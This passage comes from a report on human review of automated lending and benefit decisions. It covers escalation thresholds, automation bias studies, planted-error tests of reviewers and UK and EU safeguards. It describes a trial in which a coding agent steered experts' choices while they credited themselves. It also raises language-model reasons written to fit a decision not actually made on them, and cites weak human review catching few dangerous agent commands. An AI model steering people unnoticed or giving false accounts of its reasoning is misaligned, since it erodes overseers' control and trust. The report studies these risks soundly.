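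Fixed triggers miss applications that look ordinary but are hard for the model to decide. Under selective prediction, the model decides only the cases in which its confidence is high enough and leaves the rest to a person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases the model decides alone its coverage.

The bank can work out how confident the software must be by comparing two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the software's proposed outcome is wrong, meaning that a full and accurate reading of the file would change it. This differs from the applicant's risk of default, since a model can classify a risky applicant as outside the bank's limits with near certainty. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong.

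- Leaving the case to the software has an expected cost of *pL*.
- Escalating it has an expected cost of *r* + *hL*.

Escalation is cheaper when *pL* > *r* + *hL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule: escalate when *p* > *r*/*L* + *h*.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £400, a review costs £12 and reviewers get 5% of cases wrong. The threshold for escalation is then a chance of error of 12/400 + 0.05, or 8%. An application with a 20% chance of error would cost £80 on average if the software decided it and £32 if an officer did, so the bank should escalate it. At 6%, the software's expected cost is £24, so a review would cost more than it saved.

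The rule derives from Chow's 1970 pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with a cost-based version, in which a machine declines to answer when its expected loss exceeds the cost of declining. Setting *h* to zero in the bank's formula gives this version, with a threshold of 0.03. Allowing for the officer's own mistakes raises the threshold, so the bank escalates fewer cases.

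The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count towards *L*. If the bank counted only the £60 profit it loses by turning away a good customer, the threshold would be 0.25, and an applicant with a one-in-five chance of being wrongly refused would not reach an officer. Wrongful approvals have different costs, so the bank may need a separate threshold for them.

### A test of selective automation

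Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of rule on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements as true or false. Beside each statement they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. They got 73.5% right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI.

Within that average, participants did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. At an estimate of 50%, the AI was no better than chance, while participants were right 62% of the time. The researchers wanted the highest accuracy and did not include the cost of a review, so the bank's formula reduces to escalating when *p* exceeds *h*, which is where they set their threshold.

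In a September 2024 experiment, new participants made 80,000 judgements under several designs. Automating the cases where the AI was confident and sending the rest to people produced 74.9% accuracy. Accuracy was lower, at 72.3%, when people decided every case with the AI's help, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much where the AI was confident. The mixed design was also 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation.

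That advantage shrinks as models improve. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Similarly, a bank would escalate few cases if its model's error probability rarely exceeded 0.08. However, the participants were amateurs checking facts, and a trained officer who can phone the applicant may contribute much more.

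### Predicting whether the reviewer would do better

The formula above uses the same *h* for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learned deferral (usually called "learning to defer") uses past decisions to predict when a person would do better than the machine. One method Pesenti and colleagues tested trains a classifier together with a model of human error, then compares their confidence.

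Suppose the software has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of two applicants. The first has irregular freelance earnings, which an officer can check against her invoices. The officer's predicted error rate is 4% and the threshold for escalating her case is 7%, so the bank escalates it. The second has just moved to the country and has almost no credit history. An officer would have little more information than the software and would be wrong 18% of the time. The threshold for this applicant is 21%, so the software decides the case.

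This allocation reduces errors for a given budget, but it is hard to justify to the second applicant, who was as likely as the first to get a wrong decision. A better response is to ask her for foreign bank statements or a reference from her landlord, which could make both the software and the officer more accurate.

The bank would also need a good record of its officers' past decisions, including which ones were wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover missing records, changes in how experts behave or limits on their availability. If the bank's best mortgage officer leaves, a rule trained on her work will keep sending mortgages to her replacement as if nothing had changed. The paper also warns of error rates that differ between groups and of unclear accountability when a model and a person share a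 decision.

### Bad probabilities and confident errors

A threshold of 0.08 is useful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the cases it rates at 0.08 are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of case, so a bank could set one for refusals and another for approvals.

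Language models can be badly calibrated. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on mathematics problems but almost useless on medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A bank that treated unanimous answers as certain would escalate none of them, although their error rates of 21% and 32% are far above its threshold.

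In simulations on the medical questions, a rule that treated the agreement score as accurate led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from experts' corrections. The models were small, and larger ones may be better calibrated, but a bank can find out only by testing its own model on its own applicants.

Unusual cases can also produce errors that the model rates as unlikely. Suppose an employer changes the layout of its payslips and the software reads a monthly salary as an annual one. The applicant's income then appears far too low, so the model estimates a low probability of error and her application does not reach the threshold for human review. The bank needs a separate trigger for applications unlike those in the model's training data, such as one with a salary far below the normal range for the stated job.

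Mistakes like this can persist because the bank learns only from the cases it escalates. In the setting Saketos and colleagues studied, nobody checks the answers the system accepts, so if a rule starts accepting the model's answers too early, the errors that would reveal the problem go unnoticed. Their algorithm treats each confidence level as unreliable until experts have reviewed enough examples. The bank could also send officers a small random sample of confident cases to estimate how often the software is confidently wrong.

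### What a full queue does to the rule

Reviewing one case delays the others in the queue. If the extra delay costs £20, the bank should add it to the £12 review cost, which raises the threshold from 0.08 to 0.13. Saketos and colleagues proved that the best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the full cost of deferral, including future congestion, so it accepts less reliable answers from the machine as the backlog grows.

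This makes sense for a stream of interchangeable questions, but it is awkward for decisions about people. An applicant whose case has a 10% chance of model error would reach an officer on a quiet day but get an automated refusal on a busy one. In the experiments, the queue held at most eight cases, and when it was full the system had to accept the model's answer. A bank can instead keep the application pending, and it should do so whenever its legal position depends on a person deciding, even if the formula assigns the case to the software.

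### How reviewers respond to escalated cases

The threshold formula also assumes that reviewers handle an escalated case as they would any other. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each decided three cases without AI and six with it.

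Clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on conditions where the AI was likely to mislead them. Showing them the AI's wrong predictions cut this to 50%. A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of those predictions, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. But compared with clinicians working without AI, this group more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

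In a fraud team, the bias could easily go the other way. An officer may assume that an honest applicant's file would never have reached her desk. The Dutch regulator similarly fears that a label such as "potential fraudster" affects everything that follows.

The mix of escalated cases also affects reviewers' accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the model decided 90% of cases, the methods sent 38% to 48% of the rarer class to a person. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 escalated images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. People who saw an equal mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% when nine in ten images were smooth and 79% when one in ten was.

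The participants seem to have expected a more even mix and started doubting correct answers after a long run of identical ones, although the evidence for this explanation is exploratory. If nearly all the bank's escalated applicants deserved a loan, an officer might begin refusing some because so many approvals in a row felt wrong. Telling officers roughly what mix to expect could help. The random sample of confident cases could also help, because an officer who knows that her pile includes them has less reason to infer anything from being sent a file.

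### The cases that nobody escalates

Suppose the bank escalates 15% of its 10,000 daily applications. The software would be wrong in 20% of those cases and in 2% of the others, while officers are wrong in 5% of the cases they review.

| | Cases | Errors with full automation | Errors with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,500 | 300 | 75 |
| Not escalated | 8,500 | 170 | 170 |
| Total | 10,000 | 470 | 245 |

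The bank spends £18,000 on reviews and prevents 225 errors that would have cost £90,000. But the other 8,500 decisions are still solely automated. The ICO's objection to spot checks applies equally to files that a threshold leaves to the software, however carefully the bank chose it.

A British bank therefore owes those 8,500 applicants the ADM safeguards, and a bank in the EU needs one of the three exceptions. The safeguards matter because 170 of the 245 remaining errors are in files that no officer has opened. To keep every refusal outside the rules, the bank has to escalate all refusals and use the threshold only to choose which approvals to check.

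Routing a case can itself be a decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a system predicts patients' risk levels and uses them for triage without meaningful human involvement, which makes the triage automated decision-making. Delaying a loan application by a day probably has no significant effect on the applicant. But if a council's software sends a housing benefit claim to a fraud team and this delays the benefit by six weeks, the referral may be a significant decision that no person made.

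### A protocol for individual cases

An escalation rule also has to specify what happens after it selects a case. The bank's protocol might look like this.

| Part | The bank's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An error probability above 0.08, a loan above £25,000, missing income data, an unusual application or a request for a person |
| Recipient | A loan officer with authority to approve or refuse, and a named deputy |
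| Information passed on | The application and documents, the facts behind the score, and the reason for escalation in neutral words |
| Time limit | Two working days, which the bank tells the applicant at the start |
| If nobody answers | The case goes to the deputy and stays open, and the software sends no refusal |

The officer needs more than the file alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the machine has one feature of a case and the expert has another. Each alone is right half the time, so handing cases from one to the other never improves accuracy, but combining the machine's signal with what the expert knows does. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, showing people the AI's estimate on uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The officer can learn very little from a score near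 50%, but she may learn a lot from the missed payment that produced it. "Two addresses do not match" is also a better reason to show her than "high risk", because she can check it.

The time limit has to match the number of staff. If each officer spends 12 minutes on a case and reviews cases for six hours a day, 1,500 cases a day require 50 officers. With only 40, the backlog grows by 300 cases a day, and after eight working days a new case waits two days before anyone opens it.

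The bank's legal position depends most on what happens when the time limit passes. If the software then sends the refusal by default, the decision is solely automated, even though, according to the manual, an officer reviews such cases. An automatic approval would also be solely automated. For a new loan, the bank can avoid the problem by keeping the case open. For a benefit already in payment, the equivalent default is to keep paying until someone decides.

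Managers should also track how many cases reach the deputy. If the number keeps rising, the bank can hire more officers or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold leaves more applicants with a solely automated decision.

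## How reviewers judge machine recommendations, and how to test them

The bank's escalation rule assumes that loan officers get 5% of cases wrong. If they got 20% wrong, the escalation threshold would rise from 8% to 23%, and the bank would do better to leave an application with a 20% chance of model error to the software. Asking officers whether they check the output would not reveal their actual error rate. In the survey of AI adopters that the ICO cites, only 2% reported no oversight, but a firm can look at every output and still miss most of the mistakes.

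### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she refuses a good applicant because the software wrongly recommended refusal, and an error of omission if she accepts a forged payslip because the software did not flag it.

Researchers can study errors of commission by giving people advice they know to be wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with an AI suggestion beside each one. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but the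 share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced group.

The advice itself may matter more than whether it comes from a machine. The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate under either label. A bank that replaced its model's recommendations with a junior analyst's might therefore have much the same problem.

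Some studies find far less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US military academy at West Point and members of the public on identifying aircraft. Participants first gave their own answer, using a guide, and then saw a recommendation. They switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, which the researchers counted as automation bias, in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Having a guide and committing to an answer first may both have helped, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

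*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests another reason why results differ so much. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four gave experts a task from their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker across studies of this type. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly.

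That is encouraging for a bank whose officers have time to care about each applicant, but less so for one that pays them by the file, because they then have the same reason to hurry as the online workers. Incentives also cannot explain everything, since the radiologists were experts reading the kind of scan they read at work.

### Hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) on decisions closer to the bank's. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well.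 A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with the generic AI saw how it weighted each characteristic, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

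The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI, so the warning did not make them more sceptical. When working alone, they had favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italian applicants.

However, neither AI influenced the professionals strongly. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, and on average they earned no more with an AI than without one. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. By overriding the AI so often, the professionals lost most of its benefit, but they did not remove its discrimination.

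The task was a game with small payments, and predicting who can add quickly is simpler than judging a mortgage application. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, so no single choice was clearly wrong.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals help explain the result. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

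### Experts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate an action's effect. Each specialist analysed data with a coding agent and then made a policy recommendation. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and the agent argued honestly for its side.

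Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that leaves out an applicant's freelance earnings could steer a loan officer in the same way, well before she reads its recommendation.

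Since both options were defensible, the trial measured deference, not failure to catch errors. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists other limits. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers had also told the agent to take a side, and they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives researchers some room to choose a favorable analysis, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. Agents also favor certain options without being told to. In a check with no assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

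The trial casts doubt on records as proof of human involvement. A loan officer may sincerely give the software's reasons as her own in her case notes. The bank could compare her notes with the explanations on her screen. If the same phrases appear in both, in file after file, the notes prove little more than that she read the explanations.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Research supports the Dutch regulator's suggestion that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's output. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, such steps reduce over-reliance.

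Forming a view before seeing the recommendation may not be enough by itself. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent gave its view before the specialist had taken a position. When the specialist had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the specialist switched 60% of the time. People easily give up an opinion they formed in passing, so the bank could make its officer enter "approve" or "refuse" and a short reason before the score appears, then explain any change. That might stop her from switching for a poor reason, though it could also make her cling to a bad first answer.

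Recording the officer's first answer also lets the bank measure automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of how pathologists use AI, adopts a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, the rate at which wrong output overturns a correct first judgement. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing someone. If the officer changed her answer from "approve" to "refuse", the software misled her. If she entered "refuse" from the start, she made the mistake before seeing the recommendation, so hiding the score for longer would not have helped. She may need better training or a fuller file.

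The main drawback is the time it takes. An officer has to read the whole file before she can form her own view, so this design doesn't suit a bank that relies on the score to speed up her work. Such a bank could still use the method on a random sample, perhaps one file in ten, to measure how often officers change a correct answer after seeing the score.

### What to put on the review screen

Many designers would add an explanation of each recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how written explanations affect appropriate reliance, meaning following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input.

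The paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, because the overall score can mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and reviewers who used to follow it 70% of the time now follow it 75% of the time, in both cases regardless of whether it is right. They gain four correct decisions where the AI is right and lose one where it is wrong. Their score rises by three points, although they catch fewer errors and are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

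In the experiment, people were less willing to correct wrong advice when it was split by type of input. Explanations did not measurably reduce their willingness. More detail on screen can evidently make a recommendation look sounder than it is.

Explanations are most useful when they make the output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. If an explanation lists "Monthly income of £310", a loan officer can compare it with a payslip for £3,100 and find the error in seconds. If it says "This applicant resembles previous customers who defaulted", she would have to assess the whole application herself to check it.

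The payslip is also independent evidence, because it would show the same figure whatever the model concluded. A chart of the factors behind the score comes from the model, so if the model misread the payslip, the chart will repeat the error in a more convincing form. The bank should show reviewers the original documents first and mark any figure that the software has extracted or inferred.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, but the study can't show which caused which. Some participants said they trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the evidence, and a bank would want its officers to react the same way.

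### Effort, time and the price of disagreeing

Review screens often make it easier to agree with a recommendation than to disagree, and this affects what reviewers decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

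At the bank, accepting a refusal might take one click, while overriding it takes a reason code, a paragraph of justification and a manager's signature. If the extra steps take four minutes, they use up a third of the officer's 12 minutes. Asking for a one-sentence reason whether the officer accepts or overrides would remove most of the difference in effort.

It is unclear whether reviewers with more time catch more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. This is plausible, since six extra minutes help if an officer uses them to telephone an employer, but not if she spends them looking at the same score. Time pressure is also just one part of workload. An officer reading her thirtieth file at five o'clock may be tired even if she has 12 minutes for it.

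Reviewers may also face penalties for disagreeing with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where an employer measures throughput, overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career. It also recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The JRC's interviews suggest that this advice is needed, but they record what professionals said about their work, so they don't show what happens when an employer removes the penalty.

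Even an employer that punishes nobody may discourage overrides. Suppose a loan officer overrides a refusal and the customer defaults a year later. The bank can trace the loss to her. If she accepts a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody at the bank finds out. She hears only about the overrides that went badly, so she will probably learn to override less often. Telling her about the wrong refusals she accepted would correct this, but the bank first has to find them.

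### The same override rate from good and bad reviewers

The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which reviewers depart from the system's output. It is the easiest figure to collect about reviewers, but a poor guide to how well they review. The table shows four officers who each review 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations from a system, 200 (2%) of which are wrong.

| Officer | Overrides | Errors caught | Right decisions changed to wrong | Errors at the end |
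|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides 2% of cases at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| Perfect | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the officers have an override rate of exactly 2%. One of them removes every error, while another catches only 2% of the errors and nearly doubles the total number of errors. A regulator who treated the override rate as proof of careful review would judge both officers equally careful.

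The officer who catches 60% of errors reduces the total only from 200 to 160, because she also overturns 80 correct decisions. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer lowers the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. This is hard when errors are rare. Right recommendations here outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so she has to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one. The JRC's participants disagreed with their AI very often, with no benefit.

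The count weights all errors equally, but a bank might not. If a wrongful refusal harms an applicant much more than a wrongful approval harms the bank, an officer who overturns too many refusals could still do more good than harm.

An override rate of zero is more informative. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, 1,000 files will almost certainly contain some errors, and an officer who overrides nothing must have missed them. The bank can therefore safely treat a rate of zero as a reason to investigate, but a rate of 2% doesn't justify skipping an investigation.

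The override rate also changes for reasons unconnected with the reviewer. If an update halves the system's errors, a perfect officer's rate falls from 2% to 1%, and her manager may think she has become complacent. Setting a target for the rate would be worse, because officers could easily meet it by overturning some borderline files.

### Planting 50 known errors

The bank can tell good reviewers from bad ones by planting errors in their work. It takes 50 applications that experienced staff have already checked thoroughly, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The perfect officer catches all 50, and the third officer in the table catches about 30. The officer who overrides at random catches one on average, and would catch five or more in only about one in 300 tests.

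The radiology study used this method by including 12 wrong suggestions among 40 scans. Anthropic used a version of it for AI agents in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, according to the company's blog, as cited by mvidmar in *The AI Architect*.

Without planted errors, the bank would have to find natural ones. At an error rate of 2%, it would need about 2,500 files to get 50 errors, and a second officer would need 500 hours to reread those files at 12 minutes each. She might also miss some of the errors that the first officer missed.

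Fifty planted errors are enough to separate a careful reviewer from a careless one, but not to rank good ones. An officer who catches 40 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but her true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If she caught eight out of ten, the range would be 49% to 94%. To compare two colleagues with catch rates of 75% and 85%, a bank would need several hundred planted errors for each, so it is better to use the test on whole teams.

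The planted errors should be as varied as real ones, and the bank should report results for each kind of error. A team's results might look like this.

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Salary with a missing digit | 20 | 19 |
| Freelance income left out | 15 | 7 |
| Missed payment that belongs to someone else | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 28 |

The overall catch rate of 56% describes none of these well. The officers are excellent at spotting typing errors but almost never notice that a debt belongs to another person. Before training them, the bank should check whether the file contained anything that revealed the mix-up. If the screen shows only "1 missed payment", nobody could have caught it, and adding the name and address from the credit bureau's record would help much more than training.

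The planted errors also have to be rare. In the earlier experiment with galaxy images, the mix of cases changed how accurately people classified them. If a third of an officer's files contain an obvious mistake, she will soon expect one in every file and read more carefully than usual. If each officer reviews 30 files a day and one contains a planted error, it would take one officer ten working weeks to review 50 such errors, or a team of ten one week.

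A catch rate alone can also reward the wrong behaviour, because an officer who overrides every recommendation catches all 50 errors. The bank therefore has to count the correct recommendations she overrides too. Adding 50 files with correct recommendations to the test would not measure this precisely enough. An officer who left all 50 alone might still override as many as 6% of correct recommendations, which would make nearly 600 decisions wrong in the table's 10,000 cases. A more efficient check is for a second officer to reread the real cases that were overridden, without knowing what the software or the first officer decided. At 12 minutes each, 200 overrides would take 40 hours.

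A missed test case must never harm anyone. If the bank uses real past applications, it has to remove the names and make sure the software cannot send a letter or alter a credit record. Managers should tell staff that tests take place, without saying when. They should not discipline individuals over their scores, since frightened officers may start overriding every doubtful case.

The same method can answer questions that published research leaves open. To test whether review time matters, the bank could give half its officers 12 minutes per file and the other half six, and plant 50 errors in each group's work. If the first group caught 40 and the second 30, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the bank should repeat the test before hiring staff based on the result. It could compare two screen designs in the same way.

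A serious weakness of planted errors is that the bank can plant only mistakes that it has thought of and that are visible in a single file. Even if officers caught all 50, the test would not reveal a model that marks every woman down by a few points.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the unquestioned assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that where people can't, these policies are worse than having no policy, because the promise of a human check gives agencies a false sense of security, makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

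Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public could then review and approve that justification before the agency went ahead. For example, if a council wanted software to rank families for emergency housing and planned to have an officer look at each file, it would have to show that officers notice when the ranking is wrong.

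The JRC's results support Green on discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising them for the Commission, concludes that human oversight is not sufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The law also gives Green some support, because the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement do not specify what share of errors an officer must catch. An officer could meet all the criteria and still miss most of the errors.

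Defenders of oversight can reply that many reviewers fail because of their working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. A reviewer who has no stake in the answer, lacks the original documents and loses four minutes by disagreeing is likely to do badly, but an employer can change all three conditions.

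There are also reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A refused applicant may want to deal with someone who can listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But Green's warning applies here too, because an officer who answers for decisions she cannot really judge mainly protects the people who chose the system.

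Which side is right depends largely on the kind of error. Better working conditions can help reviewers catch mistakes that show in a single file, such as an income figure that contradicts the payslip. Abandoning individual review would remove a protection against these mistakes, because a public body's approval of a model does not help an applicant whose payslip the model later misreads. But better working conditions will not help an officer see a bias spread thinly over thousands of files. For that kind of error, Green is right that the organisation has to test the system itself, and that having a reviewer on each case gives false reassurance.

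Green's demand for evidence is sound in both situations, and a practical way for a bank or council to meet it is to plant errors and count how many its officers catch. It should run this test before launching the process and repeat it regularly, because review times shrink and models change. It should also decide beforehand what result it will accept. If it requires officers to catch 40 of 50 planted errors and they catch 28, it can improve the file and the screen and test again. If they still fall short, it should stop citing their approval as a reason to trust the system.

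## Human review after the decision has been made

If a bank cannot show that its loan officers really make the decisions, its refusals still count as solely automated, and a wrongly refused applicant has to challenge the outcome afterwards. In the UK, where the bank usually doesn't need a legal exception to automate, that challenge is her main protection. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy, describes the new British rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

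### What the bank has to build for each UK safeguard

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

The information has to concern the applicant's own case. The ICO does not let controllers just repeat their privacy notice, the general statement of how they use personal data. A refused borrower might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The bank should also tell her whether another organisation's data, such as a credit bureau's, influenced the result. The bank can provide this information only if its software records the key points of each decision, so it has to build that audit trail before launching the system.

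Representations are the applicant's side of the case, including facts the bank missed. The refusal letter must explain how to make them. The bank could include a link to a form that accepts payslips and statements, and a phone number for people who would struggle with the form. The ICO does not prescribe a format but wants the design to reflect how far people can reverse or limit the harm in the time available.

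Human intervention has to meet much the same standards as meaningful involvement, but the reviewer's file should also include whatever the applicant has sent. If the applicant disputes a missed payment, the reviewer needs the credit bureau's full entry to check the claim.

The right to contest overlaps with the other safeguards, and the ICO expects people to use them together, so one appeal form can cover them all. Contesting differs most from the others when the applicant doesn't dispute the facts but thinks the bank was wrong to count her postcode against her. The reviewer can overturn that one refusal but probably cannot change the model, so she needs someone to refer the question to.

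The bank must act on a request without undue delay and within a month. It can extend this to three months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests, as long as it explains why within the first month. The Act lets ministers tighten these rules by regulation. They can add safeguards, set rules on how and when controllers provide them, and declare that particular measures do not count as safeguards.

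None of the four safeguards expressly covers the further effects of a wrong decision. Suppose the reviewer accepts that the missed payment was not the applicant's and approves the loan. The bureau still has the missed payment on her record, so the next lender may refuse her too. The bank may have lowered her overdraft limit because of the same entry, and it may later use her refusal to train a new model. The reviewer should therefore finish by notifying the bureau, correcting the bank's own records and reopening any other decision that relied on the error.

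### What an explanation must contain in the EU

Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which covers decisions that rely on the contract or consent exception, contains all four British safeguards except information about the decision. A recital refers to a right to an explanation, but recitals cannot create rights by themselves.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data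 "equal weighting".

An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the decision, although the firm had told her nothing more. An expert appointed in the next round of litigation thought she should receive the formula, the value the firm had assigned to each factor, and a year of scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check her own score.

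The Court of Justice instead held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement by itself. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

A bank could apply this by telling an applicant that it used a monthly income of £1,850 and one missed payment in March, and that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. An applicant who had never missed a payment would then know what to dispute. But the bank could also choose a true but unhelpful comparison, such as saying that a credit history ten years longer would have been enough, which would give the applicant nothing to dispute. The bank should therefore list the data it used and give comparisons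 for the factors that counted most.

The explanation must also match what the system did. If the Austrian court confirms that the real profile differed from the favourable one the firm showed her, the firm must explain how it reached the real one. A bank that asked a language model to write plausible reasons for each refusal would not meet this requirement unless the decision was actually based on those reasons.

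Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a controller making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. This ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

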